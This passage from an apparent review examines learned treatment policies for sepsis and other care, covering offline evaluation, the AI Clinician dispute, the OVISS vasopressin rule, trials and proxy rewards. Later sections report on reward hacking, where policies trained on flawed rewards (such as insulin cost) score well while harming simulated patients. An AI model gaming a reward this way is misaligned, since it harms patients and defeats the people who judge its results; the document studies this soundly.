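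The advantage disappeared when data were scarce. With 1,024 patients per disease instead of 131,072, conservative Q-learning scored 15.8, implicit Q-learning 14.8 and ordinary Q-learning 12.8, or about half the simulated doctor's score. Hargrave and colleagues concluded that the benefit doesn't appear to extend to the moderate and small datasets typical of health care. The 25,370 intensive care stays that Tan and colleagues used for sepsis fall between these sizes, but sepsis has more treatment options than the simulated diseases, and the records don't come from a randomised trial.

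Better use of the same records can recover some of the loss. Shin and colleagues cut patients' histories at points where two patients were in similar condition and joined the start of one to the end of the other. Adding these composite patients to the small dataset raised the score of conservative Q-learning from 15.8 to 35.6. The score reached 40.1 when they also generated short linking passages between less similar patients. Both improved scores are above the simulated doctor's. In hospital data, joining two patients is safe only if the record includes what matters about their condition. A patient who looks well and one who looks ill would be identical in the data if nobody had recorded the difference.

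Hargrave and colleagues also used the simulation to examine off-policy evaluation, since they could compare each estimate with a policy's actual performance. Several standard methods failed to predict that performance adequately. A hospital might therefore train a policy that is better than its doctors and be unable to tell, or adopt a worse one because its estimated performance was high.

### How much of the possible improvement models find

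Improving on clinicians is harder in simulations built from real patients' data. In *ICU-Sepsis*, Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) built the intensive care simulation for which Alif and colleagues calculated survival intervals. The best policy restricted to well-recorded treatments would save 87.5% of patients in this simulation, about nine percentage points more than the 78.2% clinicians would save under the default assumption about rare treatments. Batch-constrained Q-learning achieved about two points of that possible gain, implicit Q-learning about one, and conservative Q-learning less than half a point.

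Even the best policy is not certain to beat the clinicians, who could reach 89.2% if rare treatments always worked. Poor overlap makes it hard to know how good either the existing practice or the alternative is.

Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, simulated individual sepsis patients by fitting a separate model to each patient's record. They trained a policy for each patient by letting it practise on the simulation, then trained other models only on records of its decisions. The policies that produced these records were already strong, with an average final SOFA score (a measure of organ failure, where lower is better) of 5.16. Guarded conservative Q-learning, which adds a further penalty for unfamiliar states, reached 5.82 when trained for each patient and about 7.0 when trained on groups of patients. Ordinary Q-learning reached between 7.7 and 9.3.

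None of these outcome-trained models matched the policy that had produced its data. Those policies were already so good that there was little to correct, and small errors were enough to make the models perform worse. However, these results cover only ten test patients, and the results for a second condition, dangerously low blood pressure, were more mixed. In simulated patients with that condition, the guarded method trained for each patient kept pressure above the safe minimum 86% of the time, compared with 78% for the corresponding policy that had learned by practice. Both figures varied widely between patients.

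The advantage of training on each patient separately also has limited practical meaning, because such training requires a simulation of the patient before treatment begins. Wang and colleagues treat it as an ideal against which to compare other methods. For a new patient, a hospital would have only policies learned from other people.

### Whether the score is the benefit

All the comparisons so far, including the theorems, take the reward as given. Even a perfect learner with unlimited data would reproduce any flaw in the reward, such as counting only deaths in hospital.

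The heart attack study shows how a measure that looks objective can depend on a doctor's decision. Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted a test as positive if the patient then had a stent or bypass surgery. If cardiologists insert stents too readily, some of those patients did not benefit, and a model trained on this label would recommend tests that lead to needless procedures. The comparison between shifts guards against this problem because it counts deaths, which do not depend on a cardiologist's opinion, but few developers have such a check available.

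In a simulation, researchers can check whether measures other than the reward also improve. In EpiCare, the better methods' advantage over the simulated doctor was smaller for adverse events than for the total score. Wang and colleagues rewarded their sepsis policies mainly for lowering an approximation of the SOFA score and separately tracked lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. Letting a policy choose when to adjust treatment, instead of doing so at fixed intervals, slightly lowered the average SOFA score at all three levels of personalisation, but at two of them patients spent less time with lactate in the safe range. These differences were small compared with the variation between patients, but a developer who looked only at the reward would have seen the improvement and missed the worse lactate results.

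## What the comparisons with clinicians have found

Most comparisons between outcome-trained models and clinicians use records of patients whom clinicians had already treated. These studies can show that a model detects something clinicians miss, or that patients did better when their care resembled the model's advice. Few researchers have tested whether following the advice helps, which requires changing some patients' care and comparing those patients with others.

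### Training on pain instead of a radiologist's grade

Radiologists grade osteoarthritis of the knee from X-rays. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade, and doctors might attribute the extra pain to causes outside the knee, such as stress. In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) tested whether the grades instead leave out features of the knee that cause pain.

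Researchers trained a neural network to predict patients' reported pain from their X-rays. Radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial difference in pain, while the network's scores accounted for 43%. The X-rays therefore contained information about pain that the grading scale omits, and a model trained to reproduce the grades would tend to omit it too.

Surgeons consider the severity of arthritis when deciding who should have a knee replacement, so the network's scores could change whom they operate on. But Pierson and colleagues didn't change anybody's treatment, and surgery won't necessarily help every patient whose X-ray predicts pain.

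### The AI Clinician

The best-known policy learned from patients' outcomes is the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor for sepsis. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained it on intensive care stays drawn from a set of 17,083 at a Boston teaching hospital, and tested it on 79,073 stays at 128 other US hospitals. They divided each stay into four-hour steps and the doses into 25 combinations, as is now usual.

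The researchers sorted patients' measurements into 750 states and counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each treatment. To keep the policy from recommending rarely used treatments, they ignored any move that occurred fewer than five times. They scored survival at 90 days as +100 and death as −100. They built 500 versions of the policy from different random selections of the Boston data and kept the one whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence limit.

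In the test hospitals, the AI Clinician had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. These estimates came from weighted importance sampling. They used survival to hospital discharge because the records didn't cover 90 days.

The scale makes the gap look smaller than it is. With γ at 0.99, a reward at the eighteenth and last step shrinks to 0.99¹⁷ of its size, so each survivor counts as about 84 and each death as about −84. In these hospitals 83.6% of patients survived, which gives an average of about 57, close to the doctors' score. By the same arithmetic, the AI Clinician's score implies that practically everybody would survive. Yet Komorowski and colleagues noted that attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to develop treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had all failed. New doses of two familiar treatments are unlikely to prevent nearly all of those deaths. More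 plausibly, most of the patients with large weights in the estimate happened to survive.

On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Patients in the test hospitals received a vasopressor 17% of the time and would have received one 30% of the time under its policy. Deaths were least common among patients whose doses were close to its recommendations, but Gottesman and colleagues found nearly the same pattern with random recommendations.

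### The dispute over its score

In most of the 500 versions, a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors also scored higher than the doctors. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Jeter, Josef and colleagues took this as a sign that the patient model or the scoring was faulty. They pointed out that if a policy departs from doctors' choices in the hardest cases, the deaths in those cases lower the doctors' score but hardly affect the policy's.

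In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the no-drug policy scores well because only the healthiest patients' treatment matches it, as in Gottesman and colleagues' study. They argued that the AI Clinician couldn't benefit in the same way, since it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave.

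The reply shows that the AI Clinician's advice is very different from giving no drugs, but not that the patients whose treatment matched the advice were typical. Even if a policy recommends high doses on average, the patients whose treatment matched it may mainly be ones who were going to survive anyway.

Komorowski and colleagues also reported that doctors had chosen the AI Clinician's recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, nearly a third, they had chosen it less often. Even at a rate of 5%, only one patient in 8,000 would match the policy three times in a row, so the records contain little evidence about a series of its recommendations.

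To check the model, the researchers also simulated 2.5 million patients under doctors' usual choices. The simulated death rate was 22.47%, compared with the recorded 22.5%. This match is little evidence of the model's accuracy for treatments that doctors seldom chose.

Jeter and colleagues pointed out a separate problem with the four-hour steps. A patient's blood pressure can collapse, respond to a vasopressor and return to normal within one step. The summary of that step may then describe a patient with normal blood pressure who received a vasopressor, and the program could learn to give the drug to people who don't need it. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours was coarse, and described it as an initial compromise between the available data and how quickly patients change.

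Jeter and colleagues also built a version of the AI Clinician from 5,366 patients who had received both fluid and vasopressors. They showed one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the usual target for hours while their program recommended no treatment. This is weaker evidence, because they used a different model and far fewer patients, and one case can't show how a policy usually behaves. Komorowski and colleagues observed that the patient's own doctors had tolerated very low pressure for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor, probably for a reason not recorded in the data. If so, the case is an example of hidden confounding.

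Later work raised further doubts about learning sepsis treatment from these data. *How Consistent are Clinicians?*, a 2024 paper on sepsis policies, cites a finding by Killian and colleagues that even powerful models of patients' histories could not accurately distinguish patients who died from those who survived. If a model puts patients with very different prospects into the same state, its estimate of a treatment's value is an average over people who may need different care. Luo (2025), in *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record*, re-examined sepsis policies with several rewards and evaluation methods, and recommends looking for groups of patients in whom reinforcement learning might help most.

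### Moving toward the bedside

In 2019 Komorowski and colleagues described the AI Clinician as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device that sets patients' doses. Members of the team then studied its safety. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four hazards in sepsis treatment, and the team retrained the policy with penalties for unsafe choices. The University of York's blog post *Rewards and reprimands* reports that the retrained policy made fewer unsafe recommendations than either doctors or the original AI Clinician. Expected patient survival under the retrained policy remained high, but this was estimated rather than observed in patients.

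Advice can help or harm patients only through what doctors do with it. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested how physicians used advice in a simulated intensive care room with a mannequin, a monitor, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 physicians assessed six patients with sepsis and chose doses before and after seeing advice on a screen. The researchers wrote the advice themselves to control its quality. Each physician received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

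The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out. The figure rose to 92% when Festor and colleagues included cases in which the physician asked for a senior opinion. But the physicians would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If a real policy were better than its users, rejections like these would reduce its benefit.

The unsafe doses in the experiment were extreme, so physicians would probably catch subtler errors less often. The 19 physicians whose eye-tracking glasses produced usable data looked longer at unsafe advice than at safe advice. They did not look more at the patient's monitor or chart, where they might have found out why the advice was wrong.

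The team also planned two studies with data from current patients. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a test in "shadow mode" at two NHS trusts, which would compare doctors' decisions with the system's recommendations without showing the recommendations to the doctors on duty. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* describes the next study, which would run the system on bedside computers in four intensive care units, with 64 participants, to test whether this was feasible before a large randomised trial. A registry copy, *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), gives June 2023 as the planned end date and lists the study's status as unknown. A study of this size could reveal practical problems but would be far too small to detect a modest effect on deaths.

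*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which critical care physicians chose sepsis treatments from a grid. Experts had scored the quality of every option, and the highest-scoring treatment counted as optimal. An experiment like this can measure how advice changes decisions, but its standard for a good decision is the experts' scores, so it can't establish that the changed decisions would save more patients.

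### When to add vasopressin

Doctors usually treat septic shock, in which sepsis causes dangerously low blood pressure, with the vasopressor norepinephrine. If that isn't enough, they may add a second drug, vasopressin, but guidelines give little advice on when to do so. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to find a rule for this decision. The study, known as OVISS, covered 14,453 patients already receiving norepinephrine at 232 US hospitals.

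They developed the rule on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals. Each hour, for up to 120 hours, it recommends either starting vasopressin or continuing without it. They then compared its recommendations with doctors' decisions for 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals. The values below the first row are medians at the time vasopressin started, or would have started.

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
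|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| SOFA score | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The rule would give vasopressin to nearly three times as many patients as clinicians did, and would start it when patients were less severely ill. Patients whose care matched the rule had lower odds of dying in hospital, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). If following the rule caused the whole difference, it would prevent roughly five deaths among 100 patients with a 40% risk of dying. Care that matched the rule was also associated with much less need for kidney replacement therapy, but not with less need for mechanical ventilation.

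Kalimouttou and colleagues judged whether treatment "matched" the rule hour by hour, so a patient could match by not receiving vasopressin in an hour when the rule also recommended waiting. The rule's most important recommendation was when to start the drug. Doctors gave vasopressin to 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended it at some point, but they started it in the recommended hour for only 338 (14%). The odds ratio therefore combines information from many patients whose treatment followed the rule for part of their stay.

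With so little agreement, a few large statistical weights can sway the result. Kalimouttou and colleagues capped the weights to make the estimate steadier, but capping can introduce bias. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review of the study for intensive care doctors, says they should have reported how many weights they capped.

### How much hidden confounding it would take

Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated an E-value, which measures how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain away a result. For a risk ratio *RR* above 1, the formula is

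*E* = *RR* + √(*RR* × (*RR* − 1))

When an outcome is as common as death was here, statisticians often approximate the risk ratio by the square root of the odds ratio. The square root of 0.81 is 0.90, and inverting it to get a number above 1 gives 1.11. The E-value is then 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11), or 1.46, as the study reports. An unrecorded variable could account for the whole association if it was related to both matching care and the risk of death by a factor of 1.46, after adjustment for everything in the records. For the upper confidence limit, 0.91, the same formula gives only 1.27, so a variable related to both by that factor would be enough to make the interval include no effect.

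Those thresholds are not very demanding for patients in shock. The records did not include the source of the infection, when doctors controlled it (for instance by draining an abscess), or much of what doctors observe at the bedside. Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that doctors who started vasopressin early may have been watching their patients more closely in general.

Adding characteristics of the hospital and intensive care unit weakened the result somewhat. In the Pennsylvania data, the largest of the external datasets, the odds ratio was then 0.87, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.01.

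The researchers also ran two tests that should find no effect if the method is sound. In one, they replaced death as the outcome with whether a patient died in an odd-numbered or even-numbered hour. The odds ratio was 1.17, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.44. This test offers limited reassurance because it could find no effect even if hidden frailty had distorted the main result. Frailty could make a patient more likely to die, but it wouldn't make death more likely in odd-numbered hours.

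In the other test, they examined a fixed rule: start vasopressin two hours after shock began. The rule had no clear association with deaths (odds ratio 1.10, 0.94 to 1.30). So if the main result is real, the benefit must come from choosing the right time for each patient, not simply from giving everyone the drug early.

### Whether the reward favoured vasopressin

The rule learned from a mixture of survival and short-term measurements. The Bottom Line lists the points:

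| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Each hour survived | +1 |
| Lactate falls over the next six hours | +1 |
| Low blood pressure recovers over the next four hours | +1 |
| SOFA score falls over the next six hours | +3 |
| Norepinephrine dose falls over the next four hours | +1 |
| Death | −20 |

Vasopressin and norepinephrine both raise blood pressure, so doctors can often reduce one after adding the other. Kalimouttou and colleagues cite two randomised trials in which adding vasopressin reduced norepinephrine use. A rule that adds vasopressin can therefore earn the norepinephrine point by replacing some of one drug with the other, even if the patient is no healthier.

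The SOFA score also contributes to this advantage. In its usual form, it counts the dose of norepinephrine but not of vasopressin. Reducing norepinephrine from 0.20 to 0.10 µg/kg/min lowers the score by one point, which would earn three points of reward if the rest of the score stayed the same. Vasopressin thus gets some credit from how the score is calculated, which could help explain why the rule recommends it for 87% of patients.

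A biased reward wouldn't explain the lower death rate among patients whose care matched the rule, because that analysis counted deaths, not reward points. It could lead the program to recommend too much vasopressin, but it couldn't by itself make patients who received the recommended care less likely to die. The main concern about that result is still hidden confounding.

Kalimouttou and colleagues also retrained the model with equal weights on the parts of the reward, and the results were no longer statistically significant. The finding therefore depends on the choice of weights, which had no clear medical basis. This result doesn't show whether the norepinephrine point caused the preference for vasopressin. Equal weighting keeps that point but no longer gives the SOFA score three times its weight, so norepinephrine counts for relatively more. A direct test would leave out both norepinephrine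 and the part of the SOFA score that depends on it, and none of the study's sensitivity analyses did that.

The results also depended on other modelling choices. They again lost statistical significance with two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps. When γ was 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio for death was 0.91, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.11.

The Bottom Line shows that the scoring can balance survival and time oddly. Leaving aside the other points, a patient who recovers enough to leave intensive care after 24 hours earns 24 points, the same as a patient who dies there after 44 hours (44 − 20). The reviewer also objects that the learning method did not penalise actions that doctors had never taken in a given state, but still supports testing a policy like this on patients, with a doctor checking the advice.

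Earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in deaths, as The Bottom Line notes. These results make it harder to accept a large benefit from the OVISS rule on the evidence of old records alone. They don't refute the rule, because a drug that makes little difference on average could still help if doctors gave it at the right moment.

### A randomised trial of less fluid and earlier vasopressors

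*Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock* (Peake, Macdonald and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a strategy that resembles the AI Clinician's average advice. The trial, ARISE FLUIDS, enrolled adults in emergency departments at 51 sites in Australia, New Zealand and Ireland. All the patients had raised lactate, and all had low blood pressure after at least a litre of fluid. The researchers randomly assigned 1,000 patients to one of two strategies for up to 24 hours and analysed 963, after excluding those without consent.

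In the vasopressor group, doctors stopped giving fluid to raise blood pressure and started a vasopressor straight away, with small extra amounts of fluid if needed. In the fluids group, they gave more fluid first and added a vasopressor later if necessary. The main outcome was the number of days a patient spent alive and out of hospital in the first 90 days, counted as zero for anyone who died in that time.

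| | Vasopressor group | Fluids group |
|---|---|---|
| Median fluid in 24 hours | 1,140 ml | 2,248 ml |
| Received a vasopressor within 24 hours | 86.5% | 67.6% |
| Median time to first vasopressor | 0.4 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Median days alive and out of hospital | 76 | 76 |
| Died within 90 days | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Fluid on the lungs, reported as a complication | 0.6% | 5.0% |

Patients received clearly different treatment under the two strategies, but the main result was the same. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.7 days worse to 2.7 days better with early vasopressors. Deaths were slightly more common in the vasopressor group, but chance could easily explain this. The lower rate of fluid on the lungs is plausible, though Critical Care Reviews cautions that doctors knew which treatment each patient had received, which may have affected how often they reported it.

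The result is strong evidence that giving most patients less fluid and earlier vasopressors does not produce a large benefit. CLOVERS, an earlier trial of restricted fluid in sepsis, also found no reduction in deaths.

The trial did not test the AI Clinician itself, which recommends different doses for different patients and revises them every four hours. If early vasopressors gave half of patients four more days out of hospital and the other half four fewer, a trial that used one strategy for everyone in each arm would find no average difference. A policy that gave early vasopressors only to the patients they help would average two more days per patient than either strategy.

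Peake and colleagues looked for differences of this kind by age, sex, lactate, severity of illness, source of infection and earlier fluid. The estimated effects ranged from 2.0 days worse to 2.6 days better, and every interval included zero. These results make a large effect in any of these broad groups less likely, but they can't rule out a benefit that depends on a combination of measurements or on how a patient's condition changes. The average shift in treatment doesn't appear to give the AI Clinician an advantage, so any advantage would have to come from tailoring treatment to such details.

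The trial also enrolled different patients, soon after they arrived at hospital, and controlled their treatment for a day at most, whereas the AI Clinician learned from up to three days of intensive care. Both approaches compared in the trial let doctors use some judgement to adjust treatment to each patient.

The trial provides almost no evidence about OVISS, a rule for when to add vasopressin to norepinephrine, because vasopressin use was similar in both groups, at about 17% of patients with available data. A trial of the rule would have to randomise patients already receiving norepinephrine, and start vasopressin in one group when the rule recommended it and in the other when doctors thought best.

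### Policies that learned from patients during a trial

The clearest randomised evidence for learned policies comes from lower-risk care, where a program can try different options on patients and learn from the results. Trying options this way avoids hidden confounding if the program's choices depend only on information it has recorded.

In *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* (2022), Piette, Newman and colleagues randomly assigned 278 patients with chronic back pain to one of two versions of cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking therapy that teaches people ways to cope with pain. One group had ten weekly 45-minute telephone sessions with a therapist. For the other group, a reinforcement-learning program used patients' reports and step counts to choose each week between a 45-minute session, a 15-minute session and a recorded message.

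After three months, the program's patients did about as well as those who had standard therapy on a measure of how much pain limited their daily lives. After six months, 37% of the program's patients had improved by a meaningful amount on that measure, compared with 19% of the standard therapy group. The program also used less than half as much therapist time. This is direct evidence that a learned policy can maintain or improve an outcome that patients report. But the trial compared the program with a fixed schedule, so it didn't show that the program chose better than therapists would have if they could decide who needed a longer session.

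A smaller trial tested text messages reminding people to take their medicine. In *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024) randomised 60 people with diabetes to receive either no messages or messages that a program adjusted according to how each person had responded. Electronic pill bottles recorded when people opened them. Adherence was 13.6 percentage points higher with the messages, but the interval was wide, from 1.7 to 27.1 points. Because the control group received no messages, it is unclear how much of the benefit came from personalising the messages and how much came from being reminded. Adherence is also a proxy for health, since taking more tablets helps only if the tablets improve health.

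These programs could learn safely because a poorly chosen message or a shorter therapy session does little harm. A hospital can't let a program try out vasopressor doses this way. Luo developed insulin policies for intensive care that performed about as well as clinicians, but that comparison again relied on estimates from old records. *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a review of precision medicine in critical care, finds that most AI models for intensive care are still being developed or validated, with relatively little testing in which doctors use them to treat patients.

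Evidence about patients' outcomes is also rare for products already on the market. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined the public summaries of 691 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by July 2023. Only six summaries included data from a randomised trial, and only three included patients' outcomes. Some manufacturers may have run studies that the summaries leave out, and many of the devices help doctors read scans rather than recommend treatment. But a doctor relying on the public summaries could seldom tell whether using a device helps patients.

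## What happens when the reward is a poor measure of benefit

Suppose doctors have two treatments for a condition that they monitor with a blood marker. Treatment A controls the marker in 60% of patients, and 8% of patients die. Treatment B controls it in 85%, and 10% die. If a developer rewards only control of the marker, a model trained on outcomes will recommend B even with perfect data and no hidden confounding, and two more patients in every 100 will die than with A.

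The records could easily make the marker look like a sound choice. Suppose doctors gave A to 900 patients and B to 100:

| Treatment | Marker | Patients | Died |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Controlled | 540 | 27 (5%) |
| A | Not controlled | 360 | 45 (12.5%) |
| B | Controlled | 85 | 8 (9.4%) |
| B | Not controlled | 15 | 2 (13.3%) |

With either treatment, patients whose marker came under control died less often. Among all 1,000 patients, the death rate was 5.6% for those whose marker was controlled and 12.5% for the rest. In this example, the marker tracks survival because it is easier to control in healthier patients. B also does harm that the marker doesn't reflect, but so few patients received B that this harm barely affects the overall pattern. If a hospital gives B to everybody, the share of patients with a controlled marker rises from 62.5% to 85%, but the death rate also rises, from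 8.2% to 10%. The marker was a good predictor of survival under doctors' existing mix of treatments, but following the model changed that mix.

Adding deaths to the reward helps only if they count for enough. With +1 for control and −*w* for death, the average rewards are

- A: 0.60 − 0.08*w*
- B: 0.85 − 0.10*w*

B scores higher unless *w* exceeds 12.5 (0.25/0.02). A developer might set *w* at 10, which looks like a heavy penalty, and still get a model that recommends B. More data would make the death rates more precise but wouldn't show what *w* should be, because *w* is the number of controlled blood tests judged to be worth one life. If the marker matters only because it predicts survival, no number of controlled tests can make up for a death, so the reward should count deaths alone.

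### Trials in which the marker improved and more patients died

Cardiologists met this problem in the 1980s. After a heart attack, some patients have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. These patients are more likely to die suddenly, and doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats. As the *Preliminary report* (1989) of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) noted, nobody yet knew whether treatment with these drugs saved lives, so the trial tested whether it did.

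According to the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989*, the researchers randomised only patients whose extra beats one of the drugs could suppress. Judged by suppression of extra beats, the treatment therefore worked in everyone who entered the comparison. NEJM Journal Watch gives the final count for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months. Of 755 patients on the drugs, 63 (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) on placebo. Most of the deaths came from disturbances of the heart's rhythm, which doctors had hoped to prevent.

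A reward that penalised death could still have favoured these drugs. If beats were suppressed in every patient on a drug and in no patient on placebo, a reward of +1 for suppression and −*w* for death would be higher on average with the drugs unless *w* exceeded about 21.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of one of the drugs, argues that doctors later applied the result too widely, to patients with kinds of heart disease the trial hadn't studied. A proxy that fails in one group of patients may work in another, so each use needs its own evidence.

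Diabetes provides a second example. Doctors judge long-term control of blood sugar by glycated haemoglobin, the share of a blood protein that has sugar attached to it. In ACCORD, a North American trial that reported in 2008, researchers randomly assigned 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease to one of two targets. Intensive treatment aimed for a level below 6%, and standard treatment aimed for 7.0% to 7.9%. Intensive treatment lowered the marker to about 6.4%, compared with 7.5% in the standard group. But 257 patients in the intensive group died, compared with 203 in the standard group, and the researchers stopped intensive treatment early. The intensive group also had fewer non-fatal heart attacks, so even a reward based only on events that matter to patients would have needed separate weights for deaths and heart attacks.

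Both trials found the harm because they counted deaths in large groups. Developers are drawn to markers because a trial can detect a difference in a marker with far fewer patients. In the invented example, a trial would need about 46 patients per treatment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in marker control at the usual 5% significance level, and about 3,200 per treatment to have the same chance of detecting the difference in deaths.

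### A simulated patient and the price of insulin

Reward exploitation, which researchers usually call reward hacking, means scoring well on the reward in a way that doesn't help patients, or harms them. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define it by comparison with an existing policy, which in medicine could be clinicians' practice. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates positively with the true benefit in the situations that arise under the existing policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy produces less true benefit than the existing policy:

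*J*(π, *R*) < *J*(π₀, *R*)

Here π is the trained policy, π₀ is the existing policy, *R* is the true benefit, and *J* is the average total of *R* over time, with later benefits discounted. If the true benefit is survival, the invented marker meets both conditions.

One of their tests used a simulator in which a policy sets insulin doses for patients with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make almost no insulin. The true reward measured the patient's health, while the proxy prioritized reducing the cost of insulin. On the health measure, where scores closer to zero are better, the existing policy scored −72.6 thousand. A policy trained on the health measure scored −43.4 thousand, while one trained on the proxy scored −599.0 thousand.

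Small changes in dose can add up to serious harm. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a policy that tended to give only slightly less insulin than the existing one at each decision, yet left the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A doctor comparing single doses with usual practice would have noticed little wrong. Penalising departures from the existing policy's combinations of glucose level and dose during training limited the harm, and the resulting policy scored −47.6.

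Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) had earlier reversed the roles of health and cost in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. Their proxy was a medical measure of the risk from abnormal glucose. The true reward was the expected cost to a patient with little money, counting $1,350 for an emergency visit because of low glucose and $0.32 for each unit of insulin. Larger neural networks reduced the risk more than smaller ones did, but they used more insulin, and their treatment cost more even after allowing for the visits it prevented. Whether health or cost is the right goal depends on what the patient can afford and whether someone else could pay, so the simulator can't determine it.

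Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards, or proxies, in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, a video game and glucose control. In five cases, the true reward fell when they optimised the proxy. More capable models often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. A small pilot model's good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a more powerful model with the same reward will behave well. In most cases the proxy and the true reward were still positively correlated after training, so a developer can't rule out reward hacking by checking that the two tend to rise together.

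They also classify developers' mistakes. A reward can include the right goals with the wrong weights, as when *w* is 10. It can replace the goal with something else, such as the cost of insulin. Or it can measure the right thing too narrowly, as when a hospital counts only deaths before discharge.

### Cost as a measure of need

The best-known medical example of replacing a goal with a substitute measure is commercial software that US health systems used to select patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The software, which Ziad Obermeyer, Sendhil Mullainathan and two colleagues examined in 2019, did not choose treatments. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and the health systems took a high predicted cost as a sign of high need.

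Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The cost predictions were reasonably accurate for both groups, but a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. The researchers estimated that removing this gap would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically selected for help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

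Laidlaw and colleagues cite the study as an example of real-world harm from reward hacking. It doesn't fit their definition neatly, because cost already understated Black patients' needs in the original records, before anyone optimised anything. Cost and need still rose together across all patients, so a developer who checked only the overall correlation would have missed the problem. Checking each group separately would have helped only if the developer had a measure of illness that didn't depend on spending.

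A biased score can also affect the data used to train the next model. Zhao points out that giving a group fewer resources can reduce the benefit later recorded for that group, which then seems to justify giving it fewer resources again. In the cost example, people who don't get extra help may continue to have low costs, and a model retrained on those costs would again give them low scores.

### Stable patients who do not improve

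Developers could avoid proxies by rewarding survival alone, but survival is known only at the end of a stay. It is also a noisy signal, according to Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) in *MEDR*, because a strong patient may survive poor care and a very sick patient may die despite excellent care. Choosing when to count deaths is also difficult. Xu and colleagues count only deaths in intensive care, arguing that a program penalised for a death 60 days after discharge might learn that stabilising and discharging patients is a mistake. Deaths soon after discharge then count as successes, as in the diuretic data.

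Many developers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, such as +1 whenever blood pressure is in the normal range. Suppose a model earns one such bonus in every four-hour step and 10 points when the patient leaves intensive care alive. It earns 16 points for a patient who recovers and leaves after six steps, but 18 from the bonuses alone for a patient who stays for 18 steps, stable but no better.

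Xu and colleagues compared rewards for treating sepsis, setting ventilators and running dialysis machines. Mixed rewards of this kind often matched patients' survival and organ function well, but did poorly on a measure of how much patients improved for the amount of treatment given. Xu and colleagues think the policy receives stability bonuses while the patient stays safe but doesn't improve. They inferred this from scores calculated on old records and did not observe it in patients.

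### Potential-based shaping

There is a way to give a program earlier feedback without paying for stability. Developers first choose a potential, Φ(*s*), which is a score for how well a patient in state *s* is doing. They then add to each step's reward

*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where *s*′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. This method is called potential-based reward shaping.

If γ = 1 and the potential is a score from 0 to 10, a patient whose score goes from 4 to 7, back to 5 and then up to 8 earns +3, −2 and +3. The total is 4, which is the last score minus the first. A patient who stays at 7 for 18 steps earns nothing, and one who repeatedly gets worse and recovers earns nothing extra.

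In 1999 the computer scientists Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that adding *F* to a reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The reason is that the shaping terms over a stay of *T* steps add up to

γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state)

The policy has no influence on the first state, and developers remove the other term by setting the potential to zero when a stay ends. In the example, a closing step lowers the patient's potential from 8 to 0, so the total becomes −4, as it would for anyone who started at 4. The added rewards still help the program learn during the stay, but they can't change which policy is best overall. If a developer forgets to set the last potential to zero, the policy receives extra reward for patients whose measurements look good when the record ends.

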